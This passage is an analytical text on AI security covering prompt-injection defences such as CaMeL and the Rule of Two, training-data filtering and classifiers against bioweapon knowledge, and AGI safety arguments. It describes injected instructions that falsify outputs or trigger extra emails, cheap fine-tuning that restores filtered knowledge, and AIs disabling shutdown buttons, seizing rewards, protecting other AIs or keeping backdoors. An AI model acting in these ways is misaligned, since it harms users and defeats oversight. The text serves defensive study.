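An attacker can still falsify content. If Alice asks for a summary of her emails, an injected instruction can make the reader leave out an important one or invent a meeting. Every action is still allowed, so no policy blocks it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan ensures that the email goes to the boss and the assistant does nothing else, but a manipulated calendar entry can change the email's contents.

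Untrusted text can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the reader reports that the date is free and decline it otherwise, text that makes the reader report the wrong answer can cause the wrong reply. But the planner wrote both branches in advance, so the attacker can choose only between actions that Alice's request already allowed for.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If Alice copies text from a website into her request, the planner will treat that text as part of her instructions. The design also relies on its policies, labels and interpreter being correct. Someone has to decide, for every tool, which values may go where. A policy that is too loose allows the budget to leak, and one that is too strict stops Alice from sending it to a new client.

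Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. The planner can't choose the actions for "Do what Bob asks in his email" because they depend on text it isn't allowed to read. An agent repairing a program has a similar problem when each error message determines what it should try next.

Another limitation, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, is that policies apply only when the agent is about to act, so a forbidden action at the end of a long plan is caught only after the agent has done all the work before it. In their example, a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. An agent may spend a long time analysing an alert, then be blocked from disconnecting the computer because it never asked for approval.

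An addition to CaMeL examines the whole plan before the first action. It translates the program into a diagram of all its possible steps and searches every path for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can then add the missing approval. This is static analysis of a program that a model has just written. It assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans, just as Rust's compiler rejects some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether an address belongs to a colleague, still need a check while the plan runs.

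### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Companies increasingly use several agents, one of which receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be unsafe even if every agent uses CaMeL.

In one test, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. A database agent fetches the records, and a coordinating agent summarises them and asks a messaging agent to send the result. The coordinating agent correctly treats the summary as untrusted data, but it puts the summary in the same message as its own instructions, and the messaging agent treats the whole message as its user's request. An instruction hidden in the records therefore reaches the messaging agent's planner, which adds an extra email to an outsider. Every successful attack on CaMeL in the benchmark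 followed this pattern.

The fault is the same as in the bank's first query, which joined a command and a customer's name into one text. The repair is the same too. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data:

```
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the summary to the recipient.",
    variables={"recipient": "Julie", "summary": summary})
```

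The planner sees only the message. The interpreter refuses any message that contains something a tool returned, so the separation doesn't depend on the coordinating agent following the rule. With this check in place, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the five models. The additional loss on AssetOpsBench averaged 3.2 percentage points, and was less than one point for the two strongest models.

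### Six patterns for simpler agents

CaMeL is meant for agents with many tools and varied tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think fully general agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so they suggest giving up some generality. They describe six ways to design an agent so that untrusted text it has read cannot trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
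|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides on its actions before reading any data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
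| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools and another, without tools, reads the data | Falsify what the reader returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

The map-reduce pattern can limit what an attacker gains. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files, an instruction in one of them could cause it to send confidential documents somewhere else. If a separate model reads each file and can only answer whether that file is an invoice, an attacker can at most get a malicious file treated as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a false one.

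The action selector is the safest pattern and the least flexible. A furniture shop's chatbot could let customers look up an order or start a return, and nothing else. One reason to still use a language model is that customers can describe what they want in their own words, and the model translates this into one of the permitted actions.

CaMeL allows more tasks than these patterns but is more complex, because it adds labels and policies to a plan written as a program. A developer who only needs to sort invoices would be better off without it. The paper on the patterns analyzes ten applications by argument and reports no attack rates, so it helps a developer choose a design but doesn't show how much safer the result will be.

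### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta describes this as a rule to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

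Sending Alice's budget requires all three properties, because the agent reads an email (A), opens a private file (B) and sends it (C). Without A, the agent would read mail only from trusted senders. Without B, it would have no access to Alice's files. With C restricted, it would send email only to approved recipients, or only after Alice has looked at the draft.

Taking away a capability is Kletz's method, but the options differ in how much they remove. An agent without access to private files (B) can't leak them, whatever instructions an email contains, so keeping Alice's files private no longer depends on the assumption that the agent never follows an injected instruction. Limiting the agent's input (A) to trusted senders relies instead on the assumption that their emails are safe. Bob would count as trusted, yet his email quoted a supplier's message that somebody had tampered with. Asking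 Alice to approve each draft keeps the original assumption and adds a runtime check, but Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it.

CaMeL permits all three properties in one session but splits them between different parts of the system. The model that reads the untrusted text has no tools, and the planner, which controls the tools, never sees that text. This takes far more engineering than the Rule of Two, which a team can apply to a planned product in an afternoon. But Meta acknowledges that the simpler rule doesn't prevent an agent from giving its user false information or protect against the agent's own mistakes.

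David C quotes a related rule from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its permissions should drop to what that person is allowed to do. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

### Measurements and guidance in 2026

For the 2026 results on CaMeL, researchers ran prototypes on benchmarks. The separation worked against known attacks, and stronger models handled it better. The tests didn't cover how often attackers succeed against agents in daily use, or whether a company's staff would keep the policies up to date.

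Advice to businesses has moved in the same direction. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) points out that a valid login gives an agent access to a system but doesn't establish what it is authorised to do there. Security teams must therefore also check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. The guide isn't evidence that companies do this, and some programmers still didn't use parameterised queries after two decades of advice to do so.

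David C fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. He says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases but few had protected them. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now building language models into their products in much the same way, and prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query that could become the default.

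## Dangerous knowledge in language models: filtered training data against refusals and classifiers

An agent with no tool for sending email can't forward Alice's mailbox, even if a stranger sends it a message telling it to. The proponents of the four-step method claim more generally that a system physically unable to do something needs less careful analysis than one trained not to do it. A developer can remove a tool by deleting a few lines of code. Removing knowledge from a language model is harder because the model stores it in billions of numbers, called *weights*, and nobody can say exactly which of them hold a particular fact.

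Much of the research on this problem is about biology. A model with a good knowledge of virology can help people develop vaccines, but it might also help somebody start an epidemic.

### Refusing to answer and having no answer

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, or train it further on a much smaller collection, partly to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge is still in the model, however, and people keep finding *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that make a model answer anyway.

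Companies therefore add *classifiers*, usually smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, much as detectors screen an agent's incoming text for injected instructions. Refusals and classifiers are both checks, so they protect against a malicious user only if the model or a classifier detects what the user is trying to obtain.

The alternative is to remove hazardous texts from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns from them. If this worked perfectly, the model would lack the dangerous knowledge however a request was worded, so safety would no longer depend on the assumption that dangerous requests look dangerous.

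### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the full dataset for some and a filtered version for others.

The filter has two steps. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training set. In the second step, a small classifier selects which of the flagged documents to remove. Running this classifier took 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model.

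The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. In the main part of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, 8.42% of the total. They compared the two approaches in a shorter final phase with more specialised texts, where the list alone removed 9.36% of the documents and the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. The classifier rated nearly half of what the list caught as harmless.

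The researchers measured the effect with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing gets 25% of these questions right, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the answers side by side.

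The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but not as low as models protected by *circuit breaking*, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Filtering did not appear to lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

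These models were fairly weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the original biology questions correctly. The questions also test facts rather than the ability to carry out a project. The result shows that filtering can keep facts out of a model of this size without making it worse at other things.

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from the training data, the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be offensive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts come from a small number of documents.

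Even for facts, a filtered model is safe only if three assumptions still hold: the filter found the hazardous texts, the model can't work out their contents from the rest of the training data, and no user or tool supplies them later.

### Hazardous text that the filter misses

A list of suspicious terms is a blocklist, so it misses hazardous documents that use none of them. An Anthropic experiment shows how hard it can be to judge a filter in advance. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to detect text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate was a large model given written instructions, but adding it to the filter slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions. The researchers had tested the detectors on documents written by a language model. These documents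 may have differed too much from real web pages, the same weakness that CrowdStrike's test cases had.

With the best filter, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33% reduction. Performance on natural science, mathematics, code and prose did not drop significantly. Two thirds of the advantage may have remained because Anthropic tried to remove only harmful content, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that looked suspicious.

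Filtering whole documents also misses short dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Researchers found that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, had learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore remove individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping general biology. Removing tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as removing documents did, while preserving more knowledge of biology. Labelling errors made the filter less effective, but filtering more aggressively partly compensated for them.

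### What larger models can infer

Scientists worked out every dangerous fact before it appeared in any book, so a sufficiently capable model might work out facts that were filtered from its training data. If larger models are better at filling in these gaps, filtering would fail for the largest models, where it matters most.

In experiments so far, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

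In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering hardly affected predictions about other proteins. When they left out only some families of viruses, predictions worsened mostly for those families, so the models did not easily infer one family from another.

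Even as the gap grew, the filtered models also got better at viral proteins with size in one of the tests, which measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a protein. They gained about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did. A large filtered model could therefore be more capable in a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one, and the danger depends on that capability rather than on the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

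All these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice and whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

### Text that a user or a tool supplies

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract in the prompt, so filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read and use a text.

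The researchers point out that somebody who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that finds and combines many papers its user wouldn't understand. One of Anthropic's safeguards researchers has said that the company didn't rely on filtering against biological and chemical weapons partly because models increasingly do their own research.

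A user who has the weights can also supply the missing text by fine-tuning the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training on 305 million tokens, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology quickly disabled circuit breaking.

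| Situation | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Protects | Protects |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | Protects | Soon stops protecting |
| After fine-tuning on sensitive biology | Protects for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| With the relevant text in the prompt | Doesn't protect | Protects |

The two methods miss different cases, so they work well together, and models with both did best overall. Even these models failed when the researchers combined several attacks.

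Filtering can also be combined with refusal training, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

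Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is a lot compared with other safeguards, but it is not expensive. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They assume that 10,000 steps are enough to restore the knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models withstood that many, so the true cost may be higher. In Maiwald and colleagues' own experiment, restoring the largest protein model's performance cost less than $80.

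Both estimates leave out the cost of obtaining the texts. This cost is small for proteins, because most of the data is public, but it may be the main obstacle for hazardous biology. Producing the relatively harmless questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used, along with similar sets for other subjects, cost over $200,000.

Calling a filtered model "physically unable" is therefore too strong. Filtering only delays an attacker, as hashing a weak password does, but assembling a library of expert texts could take much longer than guessing a password.

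### What classifiers achieve

Anthropic uses classifiers as its main protection against this kind of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier screens the request and another screens the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is harmful and what is acceptable. If a new threat appears, the company can change the list and retrain the classifiers without pretraining the main model again.

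The first version of Constitutional Classifiers increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. Its first stage examines numbers that the main model already calculates while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, which reads the request and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers found that the errors of these two kinds of classifier are less correlated than those of two classifiers of the usual kind.

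Anthropic had people attack the new system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found a method that worked for all eight. The previous classifiers had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So the new system is probably harder to defeat, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to say how much harder. Experts outside the test programme got past an intermediate version completely, using automated tools and considerable effort.

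The reductions in computation and refusals were much clearer. The new classifiers use 3.5% of the computation of the previous ones and would have refused 0.05% of traffic in a month of real use. That refusal rate covers all conversations, most of which probably have nothing to do with biology, so a virologist may meet refusals far more often.

Classifiers also protect only the conversations they run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Filtered training data would have protected those conversations too, because it does not need to be switched on.

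A company that monitors its model can learn who is trying to misuse it, while a model trained on filtered data gives a poor answer without alerting anyone. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that in 2026 Anthropic disrupted several attempts at research that could have aided biological weapons, and banned the accounts.

### The price for biologists

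Both strategies get in the way of legitimate research. When a classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The company accepts that it will block some users' requests, because it considers the possible harm catastrophic. However, it lets some users work with models whose output these classifiers don't restrict.

Filtering allows no exceptions, because it produces one model with the same gaps for every user. The Anthropic researcher who gave tools as a reason against filtering also said that removing only directly relevant texts had little effect on the model's abilities. Removing enough to matter would probably have cut out a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which could harm science more than it helped security. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the company tested this. A researcher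 behind *Deep Ignorance* replied that their own filter had brought the model's scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance without a notable loss in general biology. In their experience, replacing the deleted documents with harmless biology texts prevented most of the damage.

That researcher also suggested a compromise. A company could release the filtered model to the public, then train a copy on the removed texts for registered biologists. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The model has a separate module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and only the virology module learns from virology texts. Developers can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory.

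Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But Anthropic measured only how well the models predicted text and has not used the method in any of its products. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. The company would still have to trust its vetting and assume that nobody steals the complete model.

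### Models that anyone can download

The case for filtering is strongest for *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computer and change it. Users can leave out a classifier, because it is a separate program, and they can remove trained refusals with a little fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the study, points out that such safeguards have a chance of working only when people use the model through an interface its developer monitors.

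Filtering, by contrast, affects the weights themselves, so a user can't undo it without finding the missing texts and training on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes filtering as a promising way to make open-weight models more resistant to tampering, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties.

At least one large company already filters its training data. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained to the magazine that AI companies reveal almost nothing about such filtering.

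Because their fine-tuning was cheap, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough on its own, and that society may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results are encouraging for controlling data, because the models needed examples from a virus family to become good at predicting its proteins.

Filtering the training data of an open-weight model also has to succeed the first time, because a developer who discovers that the filter missed something can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic, by contrast, can retrain a classifier when somebody finds a jailbreak.

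## Arguments about the design of advanced AI systems

Developers filter training data and add classifiers mainly to stop people from misusing a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more worried about an AI system that does harm in the course of its own work. In his dialogue for MIRI, he applies his reasoning about the password file to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as people can. He argues that the safety of an AGI should not depend on guesses about what it can't do.

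### Why rare failures stop being rare

His first premise is that a determined search finds cases that ordinary use never reaches. Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is harmful. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would run for about 10²²⁹¹ seconds before receiving a harmful one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a harmful input directly.

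Amber takes this to mean that the attacker's intelligence is the problem. Coral says this is almost right, but the important part is *optimisation*, a process that selects for particular results. If a program has no harmful inputs, it doesn't matter how clever the attacker is.

The second premise is that an advanced AI does this kind of search itself, even if nobody attacks it. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page on a reference site that Yudkowsky wrote for, gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a numerical reward. Hutter imagined the agent's creators controlling the reward and using it to train the agent. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. In doing so, it would be correctly following its formula, which tells it to maximise reward. The example shows what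 a goal implies, but AIXI would need unlimited computation and can't be built, so it doesn't show what a real system would do.

The third premise is that designers can't list all the strategies such a search might find. To build a bridge, an engineer needs one design that stands up. To build a secure system, an engineer needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of:

- Bridge: there is a design *d* such that *d* stands.
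- Secure system: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a*, *d* withstands *a*.

The second statement is harder to achieve and to confirm, since a test tries only some of the attacks. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about AI, replacing the attacks with the strategies available to a capable AI. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, his sequel to the first dialogue, Coral extends the argument to any complex system under strong optimisation pressure, whether from outside or inside.

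Many examples from ordinary software, including the Flexcoin theft, support the first premise. The argument about AI depends much more on the second premise, that real systems will search hard enough, and for the wrong things.

### Measuring improvement and waiting for approval

Yudkowsky once discussed how to measure how fast an AI system improves, in case it made a breakthrough overnight. The person he was talking to thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the code should be safe at any speed. He proposed that the system measure its own improvement and, once it has gained more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer approves the progress.

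An automatic check can stop a system sooner than an operator with a stop button can. The table shows how far the system's ability can grow past the permitted limit before each one stops it. In this example, the ability doubles at a steady rate, the check runs once a second, and the operator takes ten minutes to notice and react. All the numbers are invented.

| Ability doubles every | With the operator | With the automatic check |
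|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5% | Less than 0.001% |
| Hour | 12% | 0.02% |
| Minute | 1,024-fold | 1.2% |
| Millisecond | More than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰-fold | 10³⁰¹-fold |

No real system could grow as much as the last row says, but the row exposes a mistake that a programmer could easily make. A check that runs on a timer still assumes that improvement is slow compared with the timer. To get rid of the assumption, the programmer has to make every improvement pass through the check:

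```
while true:
    candidate = improve(system)
    if measure(candidate) > approved_level: wait_for_approval()
    system = candidate
```

The new version replaces the old one only after the measurement, so the speed no longer matters. This is still a runtime check, but its default is safe because the system stays suspended if nobody answers.

The design also relies on `measure` detecting the gains that matter, which is harder than counting the entries in a list. CrowdStrike's validator measured the wrong thing. The design also requires that all improvement go through this loop and that suspending the system be harmless. Suspension is probably harmless for a research system on a company's own computers, but Ariane 5's navigation units also stopped when they met something unexpected, and the rocket was lost. Yudkowsky concedes that the system might not work as intended, but he considers this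 a better problem than a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

He treats the operator in a similar way. A system that acts unless somebody says "No" is safe only if the operator is present, attentive and fast enough. He would instead use an allowlist, where the system waits for a "Yes" before it uses a new capability, so it does nothing new if the operator is asleep. But the operator must still read and understand the request, and a capability nobody has seen before is harder to judge than an email or a file operation.

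Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page that Yudkowsky and others last edited in 2016, turns these examples into a general test. The test is whether an AI would still be safe, or at least fail safely, if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. The page compares an AI that fails this test to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would treat that as a serious bug even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years.

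A reader objected in the comments that this asks too much of a system with many parts, and questioned whether it must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. The reader did not expect large differences in power to go unnoticed, and thought engineers could say fairly precisely how small a difference has to be. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, then limit that part or suspend itself. Another reader noted that the two were discussing different questions, because the first had argued that the scenario was unlikely, not that the system would be safe if it happened.

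This disagreement is about the probability that an assumption turns out false, which is *q* in the first section's formula. If *q* is tiny and the failure would be ordinary, an elaborate redesign can easily do more harm than good. Yudkowsky's case is stronger when a single failure would be catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate *q*. It is also stronger for a change that is easy to make, such as waiting for a "Yes".

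### The shutdown button

His third example goes further than adding a check. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them, even if they expect it to find nothing. If they don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first build one that wouldn't try to do anything there even if it had access, and then disconnect it anyway as a fallback. Similarly, a nuclear power plant has a concrete containment building, but its operators don't intend for the core to melt.

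Arbital explains the difficulty with a shutdown button. Suppose programmers build an AI to fetch coffee, give it a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let it choose the plan with the highest expected score. There is a 10% chance that somebody presses the button first. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.9. Disabling the button raises the expected score to 1, so the AI disables it.

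The programmers could also give the AI points for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If shutting down earns 0.8 points, leaving the button alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, which is less than the 1 point the AI expects if it disables the button. If shutting down earns 1.2 points, the best plan is to get somebody to press the button. Even 1 point is too much if the AI has only a 95% chance of fetching the coffee, because being shut down then scores higher than trying. The points for shutting down would have to match the value of carrying on at every moment.

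Other repairs have similar gaps. An AI that has to shut down after its shutdown button is pressed might first create a second program to fetch the coffee. Designers could try to build an AI that never considers the button, but an accurate model of the world includes it, and nobody knows a general way to keep the button out of the AI's plans.

Arbital therefore calls implementing its principle a major open problem. The first two safeguards are both checks, and programmers could write at least simple versions of them today. Not running the harmful search would remove the danger itself, as hashing removed the stored password, but there is no equivalent of the hash function for doing this.

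### An AI without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an AI that doesn't pursue goals, called "Scientist AI". One component generates theories to explain observations, and another uses these theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, Scientist AI could estimate how likely a software update is to crash a company's servers, without having any goal that the update would help or hinder.

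Bengio and colleagues want to avoid two sources of unwanted goals. Today's models learn by imitating text written by people, who lie and try to preserve themselves. Developers then train many of these models further by rewarding them for reaching goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation may explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this did not help with their users' tasks. Scientist AI would learn to explain human behaviour instead of copying it.

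A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. If it forecasts that a candidate will win an election, some voters may change their minds. If its developers reward it whenever a forecast comes true, it could learn to make forecasts that cause the predicted outcome. Bengio and colleagues propose a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. They would also ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that its answer describes how people would vote if they never saw the forecast.

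Building an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals removes the assumption that its goals are harmless. The design still depends on no goals emerging during training and on nobody adding them afterwards. For example, a user could ask how likely each of a thousand plans is to succeed, then have a simple program carry out the most promising one. The combined system would pursue a goal even though its main component doesn't.

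Bengio and colleagues recognise that companies may build powerful agents anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI to supervise them. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is above a limit:

`if probability(harm, action) > limit: block(action)`

Scientist AI can supervise an agent whose goals may be dangerous by checking its plans at runtime. It should be a better check than a second agent, because it has no aims that could lead it to approve a dangerous plan. But an agent that looks for a plan the supervisor will accept is also looking for the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in a thousand, and its errors are independent, then the chance that it accepts at least one of a thousand dangerous plans is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

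The proposal relies on more computing power to reduce such mistakes. Its training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which current models became more prone to deception with more training. The argument seems sound for a system that reaches the best solution, but real training stops earlier, and an agent would find the errors that remain.

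By September 2026, Scientist AI was still mainly a plan. *AI Safety*, which is favourable to it, describes it as a set of design requirements that complement independent verification and operational controls.

### Proofs about AI systems

A more ambitious plan is to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes three components this would need. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least bounds the risk that it does not.

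Suppose an AI controls a robot arm in a warehouse. The specification might limit the arm's speed whenever a person is within a metre of it, and the world model would describe the arm, its brakes and its sensors. The company could then use a controller that nobody understands, as long as the verifier proves that it obeys the limit. But if the world model assumes that the sensors detect everyone, and they miss a person in dark clothing, the arm may hit that person even though the proof is correct.

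This approach requires trusting the three components instead of the AI. That is a good exchange for a robot arm, whose physics engineers understand. The benefit is much less clear for an AI that gives medical advice or does research, because somebody would have to describe people and societies precisely enough to prove something about them. Andrew Dickson made this objection in a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI, arguing that a proof concerns symbols in a model, and that for most of the threats that worry people we lack both sufficiently accurate models and the data to fill them in.

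Even in ordinary software, a proof can leave out a lot. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems whose developers had formally verified important parts of them. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where a proof made a false assumption about a component. They found no errors in the verified protocols, so the proofs worked for what they covered.

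Checking whether an agent is safe also has theoretical limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that combines a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer. They show that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program. If the agent has limited memory and running time, an algorithm can answer the question, but the problem is then *PSPACE-complete*, which means that the running time of all known methods can grow exponentially with the problem's size.

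These results apply to a verifier that must correctly label every agent "safe" or "unsafe". They don't rule out a verifier that sometimes answers "I can't tell". Rust's compiler works this way. A developer who wants a proof can choose an agent that is easy to analyse, though this excludes some useful agents.

Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are each provably safe can behave unsafely together, and this third result may cause more trouble in practice. The agents protected by CaMeL had this problem when one passed untrusted data to another as an instruction. A narrow proof about each agent would not have revealed it.

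### Does machine learning resemble computer security?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope doubts that lessons from computer security apply to training AI models. He lists ways a neural network differs from a rocket or an encryption program. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a network does little damage, whereas adding a password's salt after hashing instead of before makes the salt nearly useless. A model usually still works after developers double its size, but a rocket would explode if its fuel tank suddenly doubled in size.

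These examples show that models tolerate changes that nobody chose for their bad effects. Coral's program also tolerates a billion random inputs a second, but her argument is about inputs selected by a search. Neural networks are not robust to those, as jailbreaks show. Pope agrees that this applies to users, who search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

Pope's better argument is that during training there is usually no opponent adapting to the defenses. If a security measure stops 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it stops almost none. But if an alignment technique produces a model with good values 99% of the time, the training process doesn't respond by searching for the other 1%. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution. He adds that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself, and that people are not perfectly robust either. A decent person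 may do terrible things under torture, but will try to avoid being tortured.

Yudkowsky would reply, as Coral does when correcting Amber, that a search can be dangerous without an adversary. Whether a trained model performs such a search is an empirical question, and the evidence has become more worrying since Pope wrote. Bengio and colleagues mention a model that tried and failed to tamper with its own reward. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, cite an experiment in which standard training methods, even in combination, did not remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave when its prompt contained a certain trigger. The experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary tests and still have a rare and serious fault, though it doesn't show that training creates a backdoor by itself, because the experimenters had planted this one.

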